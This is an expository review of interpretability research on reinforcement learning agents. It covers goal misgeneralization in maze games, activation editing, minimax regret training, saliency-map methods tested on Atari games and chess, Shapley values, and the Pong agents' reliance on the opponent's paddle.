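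In this formula, π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of taking the correct step from position sᵢ, and t is the number of steps. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. These are per-step averages, not success rates for whole paths. With a value of 0.647, the agent takes the direct route on a ten-step path only about 1.3 percent of the time. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Both edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner.

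Mini and colleagues also recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. Adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

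As with the coin in CoinRun, we can't tell from watching the mouse whether the network detected the cheese and ignored it. The channel maps suggest that it did, because they marked cheese in many parts of the maze. The copied activations also suggest this, because the agent went to the spot where the copied signal placed the cheese if it was near the corner, but tended to ignore the signal if the spot was far from the corner. The later layers apparently weight the same kind of signal less for some locations than for others. A more direct test would compare the channels' activations in mazes where the agent fetched the cheese with those in mazes where it passed the cheese by.

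Mini and colleagues say the 11 channels represent a goal. Their edits are equally consistent with the channels carrying only the position of the cheese, and later layers determining how the agent responds to it. In either case, changing the cheese's apparent position would redirect the agent.

Such channels may also be specific to games with one kind of target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a similar study of a Heist agent that must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order. Some channels in the network's first layer specialised in detecting blue or red keys, but later convolutional layers used the same channels for all the keys, at different activation levels. In a maze without locks, where the order no longer mattered, the agent still took the blue key first 93 percent of the time.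 Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94 percent of the time. The summary warns that such an edit can reliably redirect an agent without using the mechanism by which it normally chooses.

### Training on mazes that separate the cheese from the corner

If agents go to the corner because training rarely penalises it, they should learn to fetch the cheese once they train on enough mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests this prediction, along with a method for finding such mazes automatically. The agents receive grids of yes-or-no values instead of a shrunken image, so the cheese can't disappear from the observation as the red lines did.

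Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of levels (the separating levels). An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training never quite reaches the best possible average, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, it may produce this agent. The paper proves that this can happen whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

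The alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the difference between the best possible return and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so a program that searches for high regret will keep choosing those mazes. Searching for low returns would work less well, because it would also choose mazes where nobody can reach the cheese and regret is therefore zero. The paper proves that a policy within a small margin ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any later mix of levels, provided that the search can reach all those levels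 and the reward is correct in them.

The experiments used three small grid games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish that can be moved away from it, and a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary training, agents learned the proxy goal until levels that separate it from the intended goal made up about 10 percent of the mix in the corner and key games, and about 1 percent in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced agents that fetched the cheese when these levels made up 1 percent of the mix, and some did so at lower shares. This supports the diagnosis that the agents had the information and could learn to use it, but ordinary training gave them too little incentive to do so.

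One method stored high-regret levels from the original mix and replayed them. Another, ACCEL, also made small random changes to the stored levels. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When the mix contained no separating levels, replay alone failed because there were none to replay. ACCEL also failed unless its changes could separate the proxy from the goal, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner, in which case it could succeed.

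The method showed a different weakness in Keys and Chests. The best possible return is usually unknown, so the practical version uses the best return the agent has ever achieved in that level. If a maze has three chests but the agent has never opened more than one there because it spends its time on keys, its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, leaving discounting aside. The estimate is 1 − 1 = 0, so the program passes over a maze that would be useful for training. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The exact calculation avoids the error but requires a program that can already solve every level.

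## Breakout and Amidar: saliency explanations put to the test

Mini and colleagues tested their account of the maze agent by editing its activations and watching where it went. Explanations of agents that play Atari video games have usually relied on less evidence, often just a saliency map and a recording of the agent playing. Researchers tested such explanations most directly in two games, Breakout and Amidar. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Opening a tunnel through the wall scores quickly, because the ball then bounces around above the bricks. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies.

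### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced perturbation saliency for these agents because they found maps made from derivatives hard to interpret. Their program blurs a small patch of the image, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. For a patch centred on the point (i, j), the altered image is

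$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole image I, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and falls to 0 with distance from it, so only the area around that point loses detail. Blurring the ball in Breakout makes its position less certain without adding the hard edges that a grey square would.

The saliency of the point for the actor is

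$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big(z_a(I) - z_a(I')\big)^2$$

where the z values are the logits, the actor's scores for each action before the program turns them into probabilities. For the critic, saliency is half the squared change in the forecast.

Suppose the logits for "left", "stay" and "right" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and that blurring the ball changes them to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5. The saliency is ½(0.6² + 0.2² + 0²) = 0.20. If blurring some background changes one logit by 0.1, the saliency there is 0.005. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 points on an 80 by 80 image. It then enlarges the grid of scores into a map.

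These agents had a recurrent network, and the program blurred only the newest frame. An object may therefore look unimportant because the network's memory already holds the information it needs about that object.

### Agents with a planted hint

To test the saliency method, Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a known flaw. They encoded a strong agent's most probable action as a pattern of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained new networks to predict the strong agent's policy from these frames. Control networks received the same training with random hints. Because the networks were trained by supervised imitation rather than reinforcement learning, the experiment tests the saliency method but doesn't show how agents come to rely on such hints.

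After 3 million frames, all the networks scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the groups' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

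| Answer | Video alone (%) | Video with saliency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on the hint | 48.4 | 25.8 |
| The control agent | 35.5 | 58.1 |
| Can't tell | 16.1 | 16.1 |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. When asked what the hint-reliant agent mainly used, 67.7 percent of the students named the ball at first, and the same share named the hint pixels after seeing the maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing the agents a second time. The hint was also easy to spot because it stayed in one place and had no role in the game. A bright patch there had only one sensible interpretation, while a bright enemy or brick usually has several. Spotting the hint is also much easier than repairing an agent with an unknown fault.

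Greydanus and colleagues also used their saliency maps on agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed little response to the ghosts, which the agents failed to avoid. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that the agents lost no points when caught. They suggest that the reward was too sparse for the agents to learn that ghosts are bad. This is reasonable, but the agents may also have failed to recognise the ghosts at all. Retraining with a penalty for being caught would test the reward hypothesis.

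### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour across 11 of them. In every claim, researchers took the bright areas of a saliency map to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They ran further experiments for only three.

One of the three claims concerned Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. Researchers had concluded that their agent did not understand the need to surface when oxygen ran low, and further games confirmed that suffocation was its main cause of death. The other two claims were about memorised behaviour. A Ms. Pac-Man agent left an extra pellet uneaten beside a route it had followed in training. When researchers turned the enemy formation upside down in Space Invaders, an agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it.

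One of the remaining claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, who wrote that their Breakout agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. In their example, the critic's saliency map lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for 70 frames.

Atrey and colleagues wrote three hypotheses of their own in the fixed form they recommend and tested them with ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. They trained an actor-critic agent for each game and made saliency maps in three ways: by computing derivatives, by blurring patches, and by masking whole objects.

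| What the map marks | Proposed explanation | Change to the game | Expected if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks around a tunnel in Breakout | The agent identifies a partly finished tunnel and aims at it | Shift the bricks sideways | The bright area moves with the tunnel |
| The score in Amidar | The agent uses the score as a guide to a familiar route | Reset, scramble, freeze or count down the displayed score | The map changes along with the agent's play |
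| Enemies in Amidar | The agent identifies nearby enemies and avoids them | Move an enemy closer or farther away | Closer enemies are brighter |

### The tunnel that moved

In Breakout, the bright area became fainter when the bricks shifted to the left and stronger when they shifted to the right, instead of simply moving with the tunnel. The paddle was on the right, so Atrey and colleagues also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear around the tunnel. They conclude that the map depended heavily on location, and that the tunnel seemed responsible for the bright area because it had formed at a place that was becoming salient.

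This result counts against the general claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. It is weaker evidence about what the agent does in an ordinary game, because the test measured the saliency map and not where the paddle sent the ball. The agent might aim at a tunnel in its usual place but not elsewhere, much as the CoinRun agent ran past a moved coin. Counting the shots that reach the tunnel before and after it is moved would test the aiming directly.

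### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, an agent could use the score to track how far along a memorised route it is, as it could use the timer that Song and colleagues studied in *Sonic the Hedgehog*.

Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number just as often, kept it constant for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran each version 50 times and compared the first 1,000 steps with normal play.

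All four changes altered the total reward, typically because the agent died early. So the agent did use the score in some way, and the map marked it correctly. But the score's brightness on the map changed in almost the same way whether the agent was playing well or badly. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its full results list three of the four as significant. All four are weak regardless, and the strongest accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation.

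The results for enemies show more clearly why an intervention was necessary. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the blur-based maps marked nearer enemies somewhat more brightly, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, four of the five correlations were indistinguishable from zero and the fifth was only −0.13. Something that tends to accompany a nearby enemy, such as its position in the maze, may have produced most of the original pattern. As in Breakout, the test did not measure the behaviour in the hypothesis, which here was how well the agent avoids enemies.

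### Unfamiliar patches and irrelevant actions

A perturbation map can itself be misleading, because the network was not trained on blurred patches and its output may change just because they are unfamiliar. Other ways of hiding a patch also have problems. In Breakout, for example, a black square over the wall looks like a gap in the bricks, which is meaningful in that game.

The formula causes a separate error because it adds up changes in the logits for all actions. A patch that affects only the logit for "left" will be bright on a map meant to explain why the agent went right. A patch can even be bright without affecting any decision. If blurring it raises all three logits in the earlier example by 1, its saliency is 1.5, over seven times the ball's, but the action probabilities don't change because they depend only on the differences between logits.

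*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) addresses this second error with a method called SARFA. The paper illustrates it with a bishop move by the chess program Stockfish that traps the opponent's rook and queen. Removing White's own queen makes every move worse, so older methods mark the queen, even though it has no part in the trap. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a saliency map based on all actions also marks the pawn.

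SARFA starts from Q, the expected return of each action. It converts these values into proportions that add up to 1, in the same way that a policy converts logits into probabilities, and calculates Δp, the fall in the chosen action's proportion after the perturbation. It then leaves out the chosen action and measures how much the proportions of the remaining actions change relative to each other. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if nothing changes. The saliency is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity score K:

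$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

An invented position with three legal moves, valued at 2, 1 and 0, shows the effect. The program chooses the first move. The third column applies the formula of Greydanus and colleagues to the same values.

| Piece removed | New values | Sum over all actions | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen: every move gets worse | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
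| Knight: only the chosen move gets worse | 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Pawn: only another move gets better | 2, 3, 0 | 2.0 | 0.55 |

SARFA removes the queen completely but lowers the pawn only slightly below the knight. The penalty is mild here because having only two other moves limits the size of D. D can be much larger in a chess position with thirty legal moves, so SARFA may separate such pieces better in chess than in an Atari game with few actions.

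Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles each. The players solved 72 percent of them with SARFA's maps and 57 percent without any map. With maps from the two older methods, they solved 41 and 25 percent, according to the paper's table, but the paper's text describes one of these methods as slightly better than no map. In 100 other puzzles, SARFA's maps also matched experts' judgments of which pieces mattered more closely. Both results show that the maps are useful for chess, but an agent may choose a good move for reasons that no expert would give.

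### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency map that explains a trained network should change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested this by randomizing the weights one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. It compared five methods on 1,000 frames from each of four games. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of each action and take the one with the highest estimate.

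Most of the maps changed considerably. The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed much less when only the output layer was random, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the action. Huber and colleagues tested two modifications to find out why. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the output layer, so the weakness came mainly from adding up all the actions. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on every weight and still have a wrong caption.

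Huber and colleagues then measured how well each map ranks the pixels. They hid the whole image, uncovered about 1.2 percent of it at a time, starting with the areas brightest on the map, and recorded how quickly the output for the original action recovered. They did this for both the action's estimated return, which also reflects how well the game is going, and its advantage over other actions.

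No method did well on every measure. When pixels were covered with black, SARFA was the best method in three of the four games at finding those that affect the advantage. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 1.70, compared with 0.15 for the blur maps and 0.06 for random maps. When the cover was random noise, SARFA's score in Ms. Pac-Man fell to −0.74, and in two other games the random maps beat all five methods. Its Ms. Pac-Man score rose to 1.12 when SARFA also used noise to make its maps, but those maps did poorly when the cover was black. A perturbation map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one particular way of altering the image.

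None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined marked the game score, while all the other methods regularly did. This makes sense if the score mostly affects the agent's estimate of how well the game is going. But changing the score altered how the Amidar agent played, so a map that leaves out the score is not necessarily more accurate.

### Shapley values and what they explain

Changing one patch at a time can also miss objects that substitute for each other. If either of two enemies is enough to make the agent turn back, removing one changes nothing, and both look unimportant. Shapley values address this by averaging a feature's effect over every possible combination of the others:

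$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

F is the set of all n features, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with two parties of 49 members and one of 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party has a Shapley value of one third.

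A network can't run on part of an observation, so v(C) needs a definition that handles the missing features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, criticises the common practice of filling in missing features as if they were independent, which can produce impossible observations. It instead averages over situations the agent encounters that match the known features. This avoids unfamiliar patches, at least when the calculation is exact.

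The 2023 paper also shows that an exact answer can explain the wrong thing. In one small grid, the agent goes north from all four squares. The return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones, so the average forecast is 8.5. For an agent in a lower square, finding out its row reduces the forecast to 8, whether or not it knows its column:

$$\phi_{\text{row}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 - 8.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(8 - 8.5) = -0.5$$

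But the row doesn't affect what the agent does or earns, because the agent goes north regardless. The −0.5 explains only the forecast, as maps of the critic did in CoinRun. Explaining the policy has a different limitation, which is that the cause of an action may not affect performance. If a driver turns left at a junction because of a road sign, and both roads are equally short, the sign fully explains the turn but doesn't affect the driver's performance.

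Beechey and colleagues therefore add a third calculation, which hides features from the agent in one situation and measures the change in its return. In a taxi game, they found that knowing the passenger's destination before pick-up made the agent perform worse. If the agent did not also know where the passenger was, it became more likely to drive to the destination first.

Separating a feature's effect on behaviour from its effect on performance helps with diagnosis. If a feature has no effect on the action in any combination of features, the agent ignores it or does not recognise it. A feature that changes the action and lowers the return suggests a bad decision.

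The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the number of combinations of features doubles with every added feature. The nine squares of tic-tac-toe give 512 combinations, but an 80-by-80-pixel image gives 2^6400. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the agent's average output when some features are missing and another to predict the Shapley values. They prove that the results are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. Neither condition is certain in practice, so the explanation can contain errors.

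### Matching the reward instead of the action

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that explaining an agent's actions can miss what matters for its reward. For example, steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid the same car and earn the same reward. Their method trains a network to mask as much of the image as possible while the agent still earns the same reward. The reward comes from the game and has no usable derivative, so they train the masking network by reinforcement learning too.

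Yang and colleagues compared reward-preserving masks with action-preserving masks, using an agent that drives a simulated car. The action-preserving masks kept all three lines on the road, while the reward-preserving masks mostly kept the white line on the right. They then removed the lines one at a time. The agent earned about as much reward without the yellow centre line, slightly less without the left line and far less without the right line.

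The attention to the yellow line, which they call redundant, is redundant for reward, but their measurements indicate that it helped reproduce the agent's exact steering. They also acknowledge that action-based maps help people predict what an agent will do. Someone investigating a particular swerve might need the yellow line on the map. Matching the reward of a single step would also help little in a game like CoinRun, where nearly every step earns nothing and even a completely masked image would usually match. Comparing rewards over several steps reduces this problem.

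### VisionMask

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) still explains the agent's actions, and trains a network, VisionMask, to draw a separate mask for each action. The agent should make its original choice when it sees only the part of the image inside the chosen action's mask, choose a different action when it sees only the part inside another action's mask, and have no preference when it sees only the part outside a mask. A penalty on mask area stops the network from keeping the whole image.

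The experiments compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. The table shows how often the agent chose its original action when it received only the parts of the image that each method marked. Explainer is a similar trained method designed for photo classifiers.

| Environment | Blur maps (%) | SARFA (%) | Explainer (%) | VisionMask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 16.9 | 16.9 | 92.2 | 95.9 |
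| Enduro | 27.4 | 27.9 | 90.2 | 98.7 |
| Seaquest | 44.6 | 44.8 | 95.3 | 99.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1 | 42.4 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| VizDoom | 75.2 | 76.1 | 84.2 | 87.8 |
| Highway driving | 92.7 | 97.6 | 95.0 | 98.1 |

This measure favours VisionMask because it is trained on almost exactly the quantity reported in the table. Brightness on a blur map was not meant to be the proportion of a pixel to keep. Uncovering pixels in order of importance is a fairer comparison because it uses only their ranking. On this test, VisionMask still won clearly in Super Mario Bros., with 67.6 against 21.4 for SARFA, but the two were almost equal in VizDoom (18.1 and 17.4) and highway driving (25.8 and 25.6). The choice of fill still affected the scores. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask scored 67.5 when hidden pixels were filled with the game's background colour and 51.7 when they were filled with black.

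Zuo and colleagues also showed nine of VisionMask's maps to 63 people, and over 89 percent found them helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. Unlike the survey about the planted hint, this one had no task with a right answer, so it measured how convincing the maps were. Three examples are more informative. In each, the researchers removed an object that VisionMask had marked. Without a piranha plant, for instance, the Mario agent jumped right instead of moving left. Repeating this on a random sample of frames, and removing unmarked objects for comparison, would show how often the maps identify what the action depends on.

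## Pong: agents that follow the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other, and the first to reach 21 points wins. An agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and 21. A simple fixed program controls the opponent, and trained agents usually beat it by a wide margin. Researchers first explained this success with saliency maps and later tested their explanations by changing the game. The agents they studied were trained separately, so a later explanation does not strictly refute an earlier one.

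### An agent that seemed to watch only its own paddle

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the opponent over 95 percent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. Their saliency maps, which mark where a local blur changes the network's output, suggested otherwise. As the ball approached, the agent's own paddle was almost the only bright area, and even the ball was dark. After the agent hit the kill shot, the bright area was around the ball.

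They attributed this to the game being deterministic. The ball and the opponent always respond the same way to the same moves, so an agent that has learned a precise series of actions hardly needs to use the screen. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to this particular opponent.

The maps fit this explanation, but they fit others too. The blur affected only the newest frame, so the network's memory may still have held the ball's position. The agent may also have been able to use either the ball or the opponent's paddle as a guide, in which case blurring only one of them would change little. The bright ball after the kill shot doesn't show what the agent uses to return a shot, since by then none of its actions can affect the point.

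A more direct test for memorised moves would be to introduce a short random delay. An agent that follows the ball would usually recover, while one that replays a fixed series of actions would start to miss.

### The hidden opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained agents on a version of Pong that randomly repeats the player's previous action a quarter of the time. A fixed series of moves is much less useful there, yet their PPO agent still averaged a score of 16.4. The saliency maps for PPO agents and deep Q-networks looked more reassuring than earlier maps because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. An observer could easily conclude that the agents tracked the ball to hit it and the opponent to aim past it.

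Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the agent's image, though the opponent went on playing as before. The PPO agent's score fell to about the level of random play, which is −20.7 in the ordinary game, and the deep Q-networks' scores dropped similarly. An agent that had won easily could no longer return the ball, although the ball was still visible.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a player can win by looking only at the ball and its own paddle, because the opponent's strategy never changes. Masking other information therefore removes nothing essential. In the same paper, an agent trained on masked recordings of a demonstrator that did check the score and the opponent's paddle. The agent learned to place the ball in the corners, where the opponent could not reach it.

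The saliency maps had correctly marked the opponent as important, but the caption was based on the mistaken assumption that the agent used the opponent to aim.

A high score does not show that an agent has a good world model, which is a network that predicts how the game will continue. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents that learn partly from such a model. It found that an agent can play Pong well even though its world model is weak, and that this mismatch is widespread across 26 Atari games.

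### Two objects at the same height

The program that controls the opponent keeps moving its paddle to the ball's height, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the data, was 0.996. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which compare only rank orders, were 0.995 and 0.964.

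A rough calculation shows that this is close enough to play by. When a straight line predicts the ball's height from the opponent's, the typical error as a fraction of the ball's usual spread is

$$\sqrt{1 - r^2} = \sqrt{1 - 0.996^2} \approx 0.09$$

The playing area is about 156 pixels high. If the ball is equally likely to be at any height, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels, so the typical error is about 4 pixels. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it extends 8 pixels on either side of its centre. An agent that copies the opponent will therefore usually have its paddle in the right place. The correlation might be somewhat lower against a skilled player, because a random agent returns few balls.

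When the agent wins a point in ordinary play, the ball and the opponent's paddle must be at different heights, since the ball has to get past the opponent. Training therefore includes examples that separate the two, but many of them come when the agent's actions can no longer affect the point, so it gains nothing by telling them apart. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which could make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

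This is the same problem as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, where two inputs that vary together leave the division between them open. Suppose the agent moves its paddle to a weighted average of the two heights:

$$h = w\, y_{\text{opponent}} + (1 - w)\, y_{\text{ball}}$$

In the ordinary game, any weight w between 0 and 1 works well. But if the opponent stands still while the ball travels to a height 60 pixels away, the agent's paddle will be off by 60w pixels. With a margin of 8 pixels, the agent misses whenever w is greater than about 0.13.

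An agent that gives the ball 80 percent of the weight would therefore fail this test, just as one that ignores the ball would. A collapse in the score can show that the agent relies too much on the opponent, but it can't show that the agent follows the opponent instead of the ball, as later accounts often say it does.

### A policy that people can read

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut in a different kind of agent, which they call a SCoBot (successive concept bottleneck agent). A concept bottleneck forces a program to express its input as a limited set of quantities that people can name, such as an object's position, before it produces an output. The SCoBot does this in stages:

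$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t$$

Here s stands for the recent frames and Ω is a list of the objects in them, with properties such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position. Fixed formulas turn this list into relations Γ, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the velocity of one of them. The last stage chooses the action a.

PPO trains a small neural network for this last stage. An algorithm called VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree, in which each node compares one quantity with a threshold. In a skiing game, for example, the tree chose "right" because the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

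The relations matter because a tree that checks one number at a time can't easily subtract one position from another. When Delfosse and colleagues left the relations out, the tree-based agents did worse in six of nine games. Agents that kept the neural network for the last stage did noticeably worse in only one game, because a network can compute the distances itself.

In Pong, the action the tree selected depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This is easy to see in a tree, whereas a saliency map would only have highlighted the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues then examined the opponent's movement and found that it follows the ball.

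The tree is the policy itself, so it matches what the agent computes. But one path explains only one decision, and other branches may use the ball. The tree also belongs to a different agent from the ones that learned from images. It suggested a hypothesis about those agents, and making the opponent invisible tested that hypothesis.

To make a policy readable this way, someone has to choose the list of concepts in advance, and the agent can't use a feature that isn't on the list, nor can the explanation include it. Delfosse and colleagues note that their list can't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man well. Their SCoBots also got the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory instead of finding them in the image. To imitate a less reliable detector, the researchers made 5 percent of the detections fail and added random errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Versions with a neural network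 for the last stage still learned comparably well in every game except Kangaroo.

### Removing the opponent from the agent's input

Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots trained without this guidance. It could also play against the invisible opponent.

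The agent never receives the opponent's position, so its input is the same whether or not the opponent is visible, and its success against the invisible opponent follows from this design. Its score in the ordinary game is more informative, because it shows that the agent lost nothing measurable without this information and that the ball alone is enough to learn from. Delfosse and colleagues say the agent wins with steep shots that the opponent has trouble catching.

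Delfosse and colleagues also describe a repair that changes the reward and leaves the opponent in the input. Points are rare early in training, since a random player needs about 2,230 steps to win one. An extra reward for keeping the paddle near the ball's height cut this to about 820 steps. They report that agents trained with this reward did not rely on the opponent. This repair would be the better choice in a game where aiming matters more, because the agent could still use the opponent's position to aim.

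Both repairs require someone to already know about the shortcut. For an agent that learns from images, deleting the opponent would mean painting over the opponent's paddle in every training frame, which nobody would think to do without suspecting a problem.

### Making the game easier

An invisible opponent is a rather unnatural test. In a gentler version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it hits the ball until the agent returns it. This "lazy" opponent should be easier to beat, but the agent can no longer infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle when it needs to.

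Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues built this version in *HackAtari* (2024), along with about 50 variations on 16 Atari games. The standard Atari benchmark doesn't include the games' source code, so HackAtari changes values in the simulated console's memory while a game is running. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, setting ten memory cells to zero turns all the cars black.

The lazy opponent was harder to implement. At every step, HackAtari compares the ball's current and previous positions. If the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which it hit the ball. Two memory cells store the paddle's height, but the game immediately overwrites any change to one of them, so HackAtari changes the other.

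PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. They still won about eight points per game against it, so they played poorly but well above the random level of −20.1. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start averaged 18.1, so PPO can master the changed game, and its difficulty did not cause the drop.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) extended the comparison to more agents and to human players. They trained the agents only on the original games, then tested them on the variations without further learning. In the table, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), and IMPALA is another actor-critic method. The last two agents received the objects in the game instead of an image.

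| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with a list of object properties | 19 | −20 |
| SCoBot | 16 | 17 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

IMPALA was among the weaker agents in ordinary Pong but lost only three points against the lazy opponent, so training on Pong does not always produce the shortcut, at least not in its severe form. The agent with a list of object properties did worst. It received clean positions for the ball and both paddles but still relied on the opponent's paddle, which suggests that poor vision alone does not explain the shortcut. The SCoBot's score stayed steady, as expected for an agent with the opponent deleted from its input.

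### The same test in other games

The results were similar in many other games. Delfosse and Blüml report that IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of 15 games. Their full results show losses this large in nine of the 15 games that people also played, and in one other game, James Bond. IMPALA still held up best among the agents that learned from images. PPO lost more than half its score in 11 of the same 15 games.

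These drops have various causes. In Kangaroo, one variation removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, so the player can safely climb to the top and rescue a young kangaroo. PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Agents in this game tend to earn their points by punching monkeys, so the variation removed the agent's usual source of reward, and it had not learned to seek the reward for the rescue. This problem differs from the one in Pong, where the agent uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

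SCoBots lost more than half their score in only five of the 15 games, partly because their scores were often low to begin with. In Breakout they scored 21 both before and after the change, while PPO scored 391 in the unchanged game. In Kangaroo they scored 0 both times. They also failed badly in some games where the change affected more than appearance. In Frostbite, for example, their score fell from 1,931 to 70 when the ice floes were in new positions. People can find a shortcut more easily in a readable policy, but they still have to look for it and remove it.

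### How far the comparison with people goes

A drop in score does not by itself prove that the agent relied on the opponent. The agent had never received an image of Pong with only one paddle, so the unfamiliar image could have disrupted its play, as blurred patches can in saliency tests.

In the HackAtari results, PPO's score in Breakout fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball were red. Breakout has no opponent to follow, so the unfamiliar colour must have been enough to cause the drop. An agent that received the outlines of objects without their colours scored 259 before the change and 256 after it. If a new colour can ruin an agent's play, a missing paddle might do the same, even if the agent had been following the ball.

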